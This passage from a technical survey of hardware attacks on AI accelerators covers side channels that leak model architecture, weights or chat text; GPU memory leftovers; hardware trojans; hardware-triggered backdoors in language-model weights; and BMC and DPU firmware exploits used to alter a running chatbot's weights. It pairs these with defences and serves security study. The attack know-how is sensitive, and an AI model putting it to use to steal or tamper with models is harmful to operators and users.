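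|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | Both | 2 to 8 | 3.4 to 5.6 times | 2.3 to 4.3 times |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | All | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet | First two | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. To measure leakage, Kurian and colleagues compared traces recorded with one repeated input and traces recorded with random inputs:

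*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/√(*σ*₁²/*n*₁ + *σ*₂²/*n*₂)

For each group, *μ* is the average signal, *σ*² its variance and *n* the number of traces. By convention, a score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak.

With two versions of each layer and 100,000 traces, the defence cut the peak score in the digit classifier's second layer from 312 to 101. The first layer's peak score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because that layer processes the user's input directly and the defence doesn't hide the input. With eight versions and much larger differences between them, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but the first layer's still reached 42.

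The stronger version looks better partly because the researchers tested it with only 20,000 traces. For a given leak, the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 42 at 20,000 traces would become about 94 at 100,000, and a score of 4.5 would become 45 at two million. Some of the attacks on Jetson boards used more than two million traces. The researchers also measured leakage without trying to steal the weights. Since any combination of versions gives an accurate model, an attacker who recovered one version of each layer would have a working copy.

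## Leaks through memory traffic, shared GPUs and leftover data

Measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions usually requires being close to it. Other attackers watch the data moving between an accelerator and its memory, time their own programs on a shared machine, or read data that another program left behind. They can learn a model's architecture, the length of its answers or parts of the text.

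### Reading a model's structure from memory traffic

Encrypting off-chip memory hides the stored values, but the chip still has to send the memory an address for each read or write. An attacker with a probe on the bus can record each address, whether the request was a read or a write, and when it happened. Lee and colleagues describe two patterns that reveal the model's architecture. One layer's output usually becomes the next layer's input, so the chip writes a block of data and then reads it back. The chip also reads the weights during inference but never writes to them.

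Suppose a network has three layers and stores each number in one byte. The attacker sorts the traffic from one request by address and finds seven blocks.

| Step | Blocks read | Block written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1,024 bytes), B (524,288 bytes) | C (512 bytes) |
| 2 | C (512 bytes), D (131,072 bytes) | E (256 bytes) |
| 3 | E (256 bytes), F (2,560 bytes) | G (10 bytes) |

The chip writes C and then starts reading it, which marks the boundary between the first and second layers. E marks the next boundary. The sizes of C and E show that the intermediate results contain 512 and 256 numbers. The chip only reads B, D and F, so they are probably weights. It also only reads A, but the host puts new data there before each request, so A must be the input.

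The sizes also suggest the type of each layer. If every input connects to every output, the number of weights is the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Here 1,024 × 512 = 524,288, which is the size of B, and the same check works for D and F. A convolutional layer with the same input and output sizes would usually need far fewer weights, because it reuses a small filter across the image.

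Real traffic is messier because memory moves data in fixed units, often of 64 bytes, which would make G look larger than it is. A chip may also keep a small intermediate result in on-chip memory, so it never crosses the bus. The chip splits large layers into pieces and reads some of them repeatedly. *SparseLock* (2023) applies the Fourier transform, a standard method for detecting regular cycles, to these repetitions to find each layer's type, size and boundaries. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full recovery of well-known image networks, but an unusual private design might be harder to recover.

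Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that also extracts the weights, even when the memory is fully encrypted. The attack can work if the amount of traffic depends on the data, as it does on chips that save bandwidth by writing only nonzero values. Suppose a neuron outputs *wx* + *b*, or zero if that is negative, and the attacker chooses the input *x*. As *x* varies, the chip starts or stops writing the output when *wx* + *b* = 0. If this happens at *x* = 0.5, the attacker learns that *w* = −2*b*, which gives the ratio of the weight to the bias.

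Language models repeat nearly the same reads for every token they generate, so their memory traffic can also reveal how long an answer is. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected computing for AI agents, a co-tenant might observe this pattern even when the model runs in a trusted execution environment, but researchers have not yet studied the problem systematically.

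### Timing a shared cache

If two programs use the same component at once, each has to wait for the other. A co-tenant can measure these delays in their own program, even though they can't put a probe on the bus.

A spy can use a shared cache to learn roughly which memory addresses another program uses, as well as that it is busy. A cache is divided into small sections called sets, and each memory address belongs to one of them. The spy fills a set with their own data, waits, and then measures how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means that another program used an address in that set and pushed the spy's data out.

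In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) spied on language models through the cache that the CPU and GPU share on Apple's M1. The spy was an ordinary program running on the CPU without administrator rights. It recovered keywords from prompts with up to 94.8 percent accuracy and the model's responses with up to 88.9 percent. The researchers tested only small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, and first had to work out how the M1 assigns addresses to cache sets. The attack matters most to people who run a model on their own computer to keep their conversations private.

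Programs can leak information even when they take turns on a GPU. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues built a side channel from the timing variations that occur when a GPU switches between programs.

Some timing leaks come from the serving software rather than the chip. This software often saves the key-value cache from earlier prompts and reuses it for any customer whose prompt begins the same way. A fast first token then suggests that someone else has already sent that text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes tying each saved entry to the customer who created it, though this would not stop an attacker who times the hardware.

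### Which experts a model uses

Many language models have a mixture-of-experts design, which makes them easier to spy on. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token (six of 64 in DeepSeek-V2 Lite). Which experts run depends on the token, so an attacker who learns which ones ran learns something about the text.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) spied on this model in two ways while it ran on an RTX A6000. During prefill, they read the GPU's performance counters, built-in tallies that help developers find slow code. The counters showed how many threads each expert used, and therefore how many of the prompt's tokens it processed. During decode, they timed reads to learn which experts' addresses were in the translation cache, a store of recently used page-table entries.

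The researchers had already run the model on thousands of known texts to learn which patterns went with which words. When the prompts were short health records in a fixed format, the researchers used the counters to recover private details with 99.8 percent accuracy. They used the translation cache to recover 82.5 percent of the tokens in the model's answers.

Free text was harder. The table shows how often the researchers could identify which of 116 illnesses a short prompt mentioned when they knew exactly how many tokens each expert had processed.

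| Model | Experts per layer | Fixed format | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 64 | 99.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 100% | 74.4% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 47.3% | 9.5% |

Other customers' work also interferes with the translation-cache attack. With three other programs running the same model, the share of experts the attack identified correctly fell from 94.3 to 68.3 percent. The attack depends on the spy and the victim sharing one copy of the model in memory, and the other method requires access to the counters. A cloud customer is much less exposed if it has a private copy of the model and its neighbour can't read the counters.

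*GATEBLEED* (2025) found a related leak in the matrix accelerator built into some Intel CPU cores. Its timing attack always identified which of two experts had run when one had at least eight more layers than the other. Telling apart dozens of experts of the same size would be much harder.

### Leaks between partitions of one GPU

Cloud operators can divide some NVIDIA GPUs between customers. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) distinguishes Multi-Process Service, which uses software to run several programs on one GPU, from Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each customer a physically separate part of the processor and memory. MIG offers stronger separation, but customers still share some components, including the last level of the translation cache, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*.

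*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. All the partitions share these counters and the driver, so a spy can repeatedly trigger moves of their own data and time them. The moves take longer when another customer's program keeps the driver busy.

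The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, and were right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. When they trained their classifier at one cloud provider and tested it at another, it was right 72 percent of the time. This test relied on the burst of activity as a model loads, which an attacker who arrived later would miss. They also estimated the number of tokens in a request with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they used only 20 prompts and a small model that handled one request at a time.

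NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. The leak is coarse, since it reveals neither weights nor text, but if the neighbour's model is public, learning its name gives an attacker white-box knowledge of it.

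### Leaks between separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU is safer, but two GPUs in one server may still share the host's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a spy program on one GPU that repeatedly timed reads from its own part of that memory. The reads slowed down when a language model on another GPU wrote data to the host's memory, and the length of the slowdown showed how long the model had been generating text.

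On servers with NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs, the spy's estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly when the researchers set the lengths themselves, with a correlation of 0.99. When the model decided when to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. Across the three larger models, the attack worked in six of nine attempts. In the other three attempts, the spy could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.

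The length of an answer can also suggest that the model refused, since refusals are often short. In two attempts on one Qwen model, the spy distinguished refusals from ordinary answers with 65 and 82 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A third attempt failed. The method did not work on a Mistral model because that model rarely refused.

All these victims kept part of their data in the host's memory because space on the GPU was limited. The attack revealed nothing when the victim ran vLLM with LMCache, a widely used combination of serving software that sends data to the host in short bursts. The attack also needed pauses of about two seconds between requests, so a busy commercial service would be a poor target for it in its present form.

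NVLink can leak as well. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used performance counters that add up all the traffic on a link, including other programs' traffic. From these counters, they identified which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of up to 97.8 percent. On Google Cloud, they could also tell which 3D character a separate virtual machine was drawing, with a score above 88 percent. They tested P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer versions of NVLink for later work.

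### Data left behind on the GPU

Contention gives an attacker only indirect clues, but a GPU that fails to erase its memory can expose the data itself. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found this flaw in the small, fast memory inside each of the GPU's compute units, which they call local memory. AMD's RX 7900 XT, a powerful desktop card, has 84 units with 64 kilobytes of this memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes in total.

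On affected GPUs, one program's data stayed in local memory after its kernel finished, and the next program could read it. Anyone who could run GPU programs on the same machine could carry out the attack without special privileges. A language model with 33 layers leaked about 181 megabytes per query.

The researchers used this to eavesdrop on a conversation with a chatbot. They assumed that an attacker could identify the public model from leaked pieces of its weights. The attacker then looked for the inputs to the model's last layer, which took up only 4 kilobytes and so fitted entirely in local memory. Multiplying these inputs by the public model's last-layer weights gave the next token of the answer.

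The recovered text was easy to follow but contained repeated, missing and wrong words. Sorensen and Khlaaf showed an example but did not measure overall accuracy. They replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version to simplify the demonstration, though they say a more complex attack could work without this change. A private model would be harder to eavesdrop on, because its final weights are too large to steal this way.

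The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. The table shows how things stood in early 2024.

| Manufacturer | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Optional protected mode planned for March 2024 |
| Apple | Affected | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips and at least one older iPad, but not in an M2 MacBook Air |
| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, according to Google | Fix released in December 2023 |
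| NVIDIA, Arm | Not affected, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in the tests | No reply |

ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* reports that an AMD GPU mode would clear local memory between programs and stop them from running in parallel. An administrator would have to turn it on, so many machines could remain exposed.

Cloud customers were probably at less risk than people sharing an ordinary server or workstation, because cloud providers rarely let customers share a GPU so directly. NVIDIA was already clearing this memory, possibly because earlier researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs.

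### Memory that survives a loss of power

A cold-boot attack works because DRAM briefly keeps its contents without power, especially when cold. Lee and colleagues describe one on a commercial edge accelerator. The attacker cooled the host's memory, restarted the host abnormally and copied the memory's contents. The accelerator communicated with the host through an open-source protocol, so the format of the stored model was public. The attacker could use this format to find the architecture and weights in the copy, correct the bits that had changed, and rebuild a working model. The attack required physical access to the device.

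Keeping the weights in on-chip memory would help against cold-boot attacks, but may not be enough. Researchers have made the on-chip memory of general-purpose processors keep its contents through a restart, and Lee and colleagues think the same method could work on AI accelerators. Encrypting main memory is a stronger defence, provided the attacker can't also recover the key.

### Clearing memory and separating customers

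A GPU can prevent leaks like LeftoverLocals by clearing local memory after every kernel. Sorensen and Khlaaf expect this to reduce speed somewhat but give no figure. NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs already seem to do it, so the slowdown is evidently acceptable. One driver for AMD cards left a gap by clearing the memory with a separate kernel, because an attacker's kernel could run just before it. Application developers can also clear the memory in their own code, but this is difficult when the relevant code is deep inside a library.

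Preventing leaks through contention requires keeping customers apart, because clearing memory doesn't stop them. In Song and colleagues' tests, a victim delayed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same memory controller, the circuit that manages access to main memory, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different controllers. An operator can block this attack by assigning customers who don't trust each other to different controllers, but a typical two-processor server has room for only two such groups.

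For MIG, Nazaraliyev and colleagues recommend giving each partition its own access counters and isolating its use of the driver. Separate counters require new hardware. Until that hardware is available, renting a whole machine is the most reliable protection, though the customer pays for any unused capacity.

### Restricting counters

NVIDIA's driver can limit performance counters to administrators. This blocks the counter-based attacks in *MoEcho* and *NVBleed* but makes it harder for ordinary developers to tune their programs. Many cloud providers also let customers install any driver version in their own virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can install an older driver without the limit, and the victim's newer driver does not prevent this. So the cloud operator has to enforce the limit outside the customer's virtual machine.

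The attacks in *SLAC* and *PAGE404* use only timing, so restricting counters would not affect them. Making the GPU's clock less precise would make timing attacks harder, but an attacker with enough time can average many measurements, and legitimate programs also need accurate timing.

### Disguising access patterns

A chip can hide the sizes of its layers by adding dummy traffic until they all look alike. In the three-layer example, the chip reads 657,920 bytes of weights. Making every layer appear as large as the first would raise this to

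3 × 524,288 = 1,572,864

or about 2.4 times as much. Since large language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory, padding on this scale could slow them by a similar factor.

Adding a smaller, random amount of dummy traffic uses less bandwidth but protects less. Only the real reads repeat on every run, so an attacker who records many runs can separate them from the dummy ones. *Seculator* (2022) suggests adding controlled noise to the accelerator's schedule, which would make snooping on addresses harder. The chip can also read the pieces of a layer in a random order. This needs little extra traffic, but the total size of each block stays the same, and the chip still has to write each intermediate result before reading it.

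Song and colleagues found that a more specific defense was enough to stop their own attack. The delay they measured depended mainly on how many separate pages of host memory the victim used, and once that number was evened out, the spy could do no better than guess.

Running all 64 experts in a mixture-of-experts model for every token would completely hide which six the router selected, but it would multiply the experts' arithmetic by more than ten and remove the main reason for using the design.

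## Malicious circuits and compromised firmware

Renting a whole machine keeps other customers away from a model, but it doesn't help if the machine itself is untrustworthy. Someone may have added a malicious circuit to a chip before the customer received it, or altered the firmware that controls the server.

### How a hardware trojan works

The trigger and payload of a hardware trojan can be very simple. Suppose part of an accelerator normally passes a value *y* to the next layer. A trojan could make it pass

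(1 − *t*) × *y* + *t* × *y*′

where *y*′ is a value the attacker prefers, and *t* is 1 once the trigger event has happened and 0 until then. While *t* is 0, the output is exactly right.

The trigger can be a particular value in the data, such as four neighbouring 8-bit pixels that form a 32-bit pattern. It can also be a counter reaching its limit, in which case the attacker doesn't need to send the chip anything. According to IEEE, existing trojans for machine-learning chips have targeted the neurons, the memory interfaces, the pooling layers (which shrink a grid of intermediate values) and the connections between parts of the chip. Most of these trojans are designed to cause a chosen misclassification or to stop the chip working.

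A trigger needs very little circuitry. Thirty-one AND gates and at most 32 inverters, about 250 transistors in total, can recognise one fixed 32-bit value. In a chip with 50 billion transistors, that is one transistor in every 200 million. The payload adds more, but a circuit that changes a single bit is also small.

### Where a trojan can enter

Few companies make every part of an accelerator themselves. Designers write a description of the circuit and buy some blocks ready-made. Software tools translate the description into logic gates and then into a layout, the geometric plan of the chip. A factory makes the silicon, and another company may package it with memory.

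| Stage | What an attacker there could do | Why the customer may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design | Hide a trojan in a ready-made block | The buyer has no clean version for comparison |
| Design tools | Add a trojan during translation | The original description stays clean |
| Layout | Add gates in empty space or reroute wires | Engineers have already tested the logic |
| Manufacture | Alter the masks, the stencils that print the circuit | Only the finished chips contain the change |
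| Packaging | Add or replace a die | The processor die may be genuine |

The supplier of a purchased block knows how it works but may not know which chips will contain it. An attacker in the factory knows which chip they are making but sees only its geometry, and has to work out which wires carry the weights. The *FINN-Tro* attack, described earlier, avoids both difficulties by entering through the tools that turn a trained network into an FPGA design, where the network's structure is still visible.

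### Why tests rarely set off the trigger

A 32-bit value has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. If each test puts one random value on the wires that the trojan is watching, the chance that *n* tests set it off at least once is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)^*n*

| Random tests | Chance of setting off the trigger | Time at 10,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 billion | 21% | 28 hours |
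| 3 billion | 50% | 3.5 days |
| 20 billion | 99% | 23 days |

No manufacturer would spend 23 days testing each chip, but the trojan stays hidden only if each attempt is slow. An engineer who could feed a new random value directly to those wires on every tick of a 1-gigahertz clock would make 3 billion attempts in three seconds. An attacker can respond by requiring two particular 32-bit values in a row. At a billion attempts a second, making as many attempts as there are combinations would then take about 585 years.

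Testing with real photographs is also unlikely to activate the malicious circuit, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and the attacker can choose four sharply different values as the trigger. Random tests won't expose a circuit triggered by a counter. At one tick per nanosecond, a 56-bit counter takes about 2.3 years to reach its limit. A simple counter would restart whenever the chip lost power, so the attacker would need a way to save the count.

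### Is the fault in the chip or the weights?

A backdoor in a model's weights also activates on a trigger, but it is copied with the model file and usually works on any machine that runs the model. Loading clean weights removes it. A hardware trojan stays in the chip when the owner replaces the model, and it may affect every model the chip runs.

Running the same model on chips from two manufacturers can therefore help locate the fault, but the result can mislead. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports on a backdoor from the security company CertiK that makes an AI agent use its software tools as the attacker has chosen, but only on particular hardware. Like *FloatDoor*, it relies on small differences in floating-point arithmetic. The chips work as designed and the malicious part is in the weights, yet an investigator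 who saw the problem on only one type of chip might suspect a hardware trojan.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* describes a supplier that splits a backdoor between the weights and the chip. This makes the attack even harder to investigate, because testing the altered weights on a clean chip, or clean weights on the altered chip, would not reveal the full attack.

### Trojans that slowly reduce accuracy

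A trojan that suddenly ruins a model's answers is likely to attract attention. IEEE describes research, presented at the International Symposium on Quality Electronic Design, on trojans that instead alter a model's weights to make it gradually less accurate.

The researchers first ranked the weights by the gradient of the loss, much as progressive bit search does. If the gradient is 4 for one weight and 0.01 for another, adding 0.05 to the first raises the loss by about 0.2, while the same change to the second raises it by only about 0.0005. A trojan that alters a few high-gradient weights can therefore do a lot of damage with very little circuitry. The attacker builds the change into the chip and does not have to flip bits in memory later.

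The researchers designed six such trojans and tested them on an FPGA running LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network. Small changes to important weights greatly reduced accuracy. The trojans needed little extra hardware, and the researchers judged that standard verification was unlikely to detect them.

LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, and the attacker knew them all before designing the circuit. That is realistic for a device built around one model, but a GPU manufacturer can't know which models its customers will run, and the weights of a large model pass through the chip in pieces. A trojan in a GPU would have to recognise the important weights as they arrived, or target a whole type of value, as CoarseHammer does in memory.

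A slow decline is hard to detect in ordinary accuracy figures. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and its owner checks 10,000 answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. A fall of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. The owner would need to check about 190,000 answers to reduce the standard error to half the size of the fall.

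Comparing a chip's exact outputs is much more sensitive than checking only its classifications. The owner can save the numbers that a trusted system produces for a few hundred inputs and run the same inputs on the suspect chip every week. With integer arithmetic, even one altered weight can cause a mismatch without changing any classification. Floating-point results need some tolerance for rounding, which could hide very small changes. The comparison would also miss a trojan that had not yet been triggered.

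The ranking can also help defenders, as IEEE points out, because it shows which weights most need protection. An attacker who knows that a designer has protected only those weights can target others, but would probably have to alter more of them.

### Inspecting a finished chip

The most direct way to find a trojan is to remove the chip's layers one by one, photograph them and compare the photographs with the intended layout. This can reveal added gates or rerouted wires, but it destroys the chip, and it is slow and expensive because advanced chips have billions of tiny features. The comparison also requires a trustworthy layout, because a trojan that entered through a purchased design block is already in the layout and the photographs will match it.

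Clean samples don't prove that the remaining chips are clean. If an attacker has altered a fraction *p* of a large batch and the buyer inspects *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips in a batch contain a trojan, a buyer who inspects ten has less than a 10 percent chance of finding one. A 95 percent chance requires inspecting about 300, and the buyer then has to throw them all away. Sampling works well when the attacker has changed the masks for the whole batch, since every chip then contains the trojan.

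### Comparing power use and timing

A hardware trojan draws a little power and may delay nearby signals, even before it is triggered. Engineers can measure both effects without damaging the chip and compare the results with those from a clean chip. Attackers take similar measurements to steal model weights, but here the owner is looking for unexpected activity.

Small trojans are difficult to find in this way because power use also varies between healthy chips. The trigger described above has about 63 gates, so in a region with 10,000 similar gates it might add 0.6 percent to the power use. If healthy chips differ from each other by 5 percent, that increase is well within the normal range. Averaging many measurements removes noise from the equipment but not the real differences between chips. Measuring a smaller region makes the trojan easier to detect but requires many more measurements.

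Buyers may have no clean chip to use as a reference, and comparing chips within a batch won't reveal a trojan that all of them contain. Buyers can measure several chips, take them apart to confirm that they are clean, and compare the rest against the saved measurements. These measurements might still miss a trojan as small as a counter that controls a single bit.

### Verifying the design

Engineers can look for trojans before manufacture by trying to prove that a circuit behaves correctly for every possible input. For a multiplier, they can try to prove that the output always equals the product of the two inputs. Random testing would probably miss a trojan triggered by one 64-bit pattern, but the proof would fail because the circuit gives a wrong answer for that pattern.

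Choosing what to prove and finishing the proof are both difficult. A trojan that leaks weights through the chip's power use may leave every product correct, so the multiplier would still pass. A whole accelerator has far more possible states than a multiplier, so engineers usually have to verify it in parts, which could miss a trojan that depends on how the parts interact.

Proofs about a design don't cover later changes to the layout or the silicon. A buyer who is worried about both the designer and the factory therefore needs to verify the design and inspect the chips, and most buyers can do neither. It may be more practical for them to run important requests on accelerators from two unrelated suppliers and compare the answers. This roughly doubles the cost, and small numerical differences will sometimes cause false alarms.

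### Counterfeit chips

A counterfeit chip is one that the seller misrepresents, such as a used chip sold as new or a cheaper model with a false label. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Eclypsium, which sells security products for firmware and hardware, warns that some AI equipment arrives with tampered or counterfeit components.

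Neither includes a figure for AI accelerators. A counterfeit chip does not necessarily contain a trojan, since most counterfeiters want to sell a chip for more than it is worth, not to control what it does. A worn or mislabelled chip can still threaten a model's integrity, because it may miscalculate at speeds the genuine part would handle easily. Counterfeiting also shows that a dishonest supplier can get unauthorised hardware to customers, which someone with a trojan would need to do.

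Buying chips from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer reduces the risk of receiving counterfeit or altered ones. Performance tests can expose a cheaper chip with a false label, but they are less useful against a genuine chip with a small malicious addition.

### The small computer that manages the server

Altering a server's firmware is usually easier than altering its silicon, because firmware is software and an attacker may be able to replace it over a network. Many firmware attacks exploit ordinary programming errors and leave the accelerator's circuits working correctly, but they reach the model through low-level parts of the server that the model's owner seldom inspects.

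One of the most powerful of these parts is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's motherboard. It runs separately from the main operating system and stays on when the rest of the server is off. Administrators use it to check temperatures, install firmware and repair machines remotely. NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI servers have one.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server manufacturers use. Working from a copy of the finished firmware without its source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

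Some of the errors were basic. When the controller checked a username, it compared the characters one at a time and stopped at the first wrong one, so a longer delay meant that more of the guess was right. An attacker could find a username of eight lower-case letters in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. With a valid username, the researchers could use a weakness known since 2013 to obtain a scrambled form of the password and try to guess the password on their own machine.

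The firmware also encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. Another flaw was more serious because attackers could exploit it without a password. The login code copied text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length, so an attacker could send too much and make the controller run code of their choice. The firmware lacked protections that have long been standard on ordinary computers, such as placing programs at unpredictable addresses.

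### From the controller to the host

NVIDIA's researchers used their control of the BMC to take control of the host as well. The BMC can act as a remote screen and keyboard, and they used it to change how the server started up so that they could access the operating system without a username or password.

Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to run at start-up, was off on the server the researchers tested, but turning it on might not have stopped them. They confirmed that the BMC could write to the chip that stores the host's start-up settings, and that they could use this access to switch Secure Boot off. An intruder with this much control can read or replace a model's weights without attacking the GPU.

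AMI fixed the flaws that NVIDIA reported, but attackers have exploited another flaw in its firmware, CVE-2024-54085, which lets them bypass the BMC's login. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025. The listing does not identify the victims, so it is evidence that attackers target BMCs but not that they have used them to alter AI models.

Firmware updates are not always a complete solution. A BMC should install only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but the signature check can contain errors. NVIDIA found one in Supermicro's servers in 2024. According to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, an attacker could add entries to a table that the BMC used to check new firmware. Supermicro's January 2025 fix blocked new entries at the places NVIDIA had used in its demonstration, but a researcher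 named Matrasov then found other ways to exploit the same weakness, some with more powerful effects.

Malicious firmware can also remain on a rented server after the customer who installed it has left. In 2019, Eclypsium disclosed Cloudborne, a weakness that let altered baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware persist when a cloud provider reassigned a server to another customer. Erasing the disks between customers would not remove it, because the BMC stores its firmware on a separate chip. A customer who rents an entire machine to avoid sharing it may therefore still be exposed to firmware altered by a previous customer.

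### Changing a model while it runs

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed how an attacker with this kind of access could change a chatbot's answers. According to its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) and news reports, it did the research with NVIDIA on an NVIDIA platform, but Eclypsium believes other manufacturers' hardware is also exposed.

The attacker needed access to the server's BMC or to its data processing unit (DPU), a card with its own processor that handles network traffic and encryption for the host. Kalaycı (2026) reports in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that certain security settings also had to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

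The researchers used this access to alter a model's weights remotely. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another generated advice for a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute and gave users no sign that anything had changed, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

A connection that carries 32 gigabytes a second could replace all 16 gigabytes of an eight-billion-weight model in half a second, and a small change in the model's behaviour needs far less data. Unlike a Rowhammer attacker, someone who can write directly to memory can choose every new value exactly. Most of the work is preparing the altered weights beforehand and finding the old ones in memory.

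Checking the model file before loading it would not reveal the change. Eclypsium's report calls this an "integrity gap" between the model the operator verified and the one producing answers, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), the report also says attackers could make a coding model choose unsafe software libraries or weaken its checks of security certificates. These errors might reach many other systems before anyone suspected the server.

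### How serious is the demonstration?

According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. This is compatible with Eclypsium's result, since the researchers needed protective settings to be off. The practical risk depends on how many servers have these settings on and whether an attacker can turn them off.

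Memory protections may be off already, or an attacker may be able to turn them off. The IOMMU, for example, is often off by default, as noted in the discussion of Rowhammer. NVIDIA researchers used a BMC to switch off Secure Boot. They did not report doing the same to memory protections, but an operator should not assume that a setting is safe from someone who controls the BMC.

Getting control of a DPU is also difficult but possible. In a conference talk, Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, demonstrated a bypass of Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and used it to install malicious start-up software. The DPU could then attack the host's memory. Operators often add DPUs partly to keep security tasks away from a compromised host, so an attack by the DPU on the host is especially awkward.

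Eclypsium has a commercial reason to emphasise these dangers, because it sells products that check firmware. Eclypsium (2025) also announced in a press release that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA has its own products to sell, and announced a new security platform for AI agents around the time of the demonstration. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible, according to Kalaycı. Their review supports the claim that the attack works under the stated conditions. The two altered answers are weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could change a model's answers on one subject without damaging the rest.

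Geller notes that Eclypsium's report describes the host machine as the easiest target, and an attacker who already controls the host doesn't need the DPU. The DPU and BMC matter more when the host is well defended, or when the attacker wants to stay on the server after its owner reinstalls the operating system.

### Protecting the firmware

NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on a separate network, never expose them to the internet, and install updates quickly. A separate network would make most of the attacks on AMI's firmware much harder, because the attacker has to reach the controller. It would not stop an intruder who already had access to that network, or malicious firmware already on the server when it arrived. NVIDIA also recommends monitoring BMCs for unexpected logins and changes, and asking suppliers how they build and test the firmware. Cloud providers can reinstall trusted firmware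 before each new customer, as long as the old firmware cannot interfere with the reinstallation.

To detect changes like those in Eclypsium's demonstration, a server can repeatedly recalculate a checksum of the weights in memory. At a memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes a second, reading 16 gigabytes takes at least 8 milliseconds, so a check every minute would take little of the chip's time. But an attacker could do harm between checks, and Eclypsium warns that they could alter the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) instead of the weights. An attacker who can rewrite code in memory could also change the checking program so that it always reports success. A more dependable check must start from hardware that the attacker can't alter, such as a protected chip that signs a record of the server's firmware.

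## Encrypted memory and attestation for accelerators

Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it is running. It lets a customer check a remote machine before sending it a private model. Attestation is part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator. A TEE also uses access control to keep other software out and may encrypt memory in case someone reads the memory chips directly.

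In *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs for trusted execution environments (TEEs) on accelerators. Many do not encrypt memory, so they cannot stop physical attacks on it, and most lack features needed to make attestation reliable.

### One write and one read

Suppose an accelerator stores the weight 51, or 00110011 in binary, in off-chip memory. The usual method, which Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) describe in *MgX*, starts with a counter made of the memory address and a version number. The version number goes up by one each time the chip writes to that address. The chip encrypts the counter with a secret key *k* to make a pad, a string of random-looking bits, and combines the pad with the data *U*:

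*V* = *U* ⊕ AESₖ(address, version)

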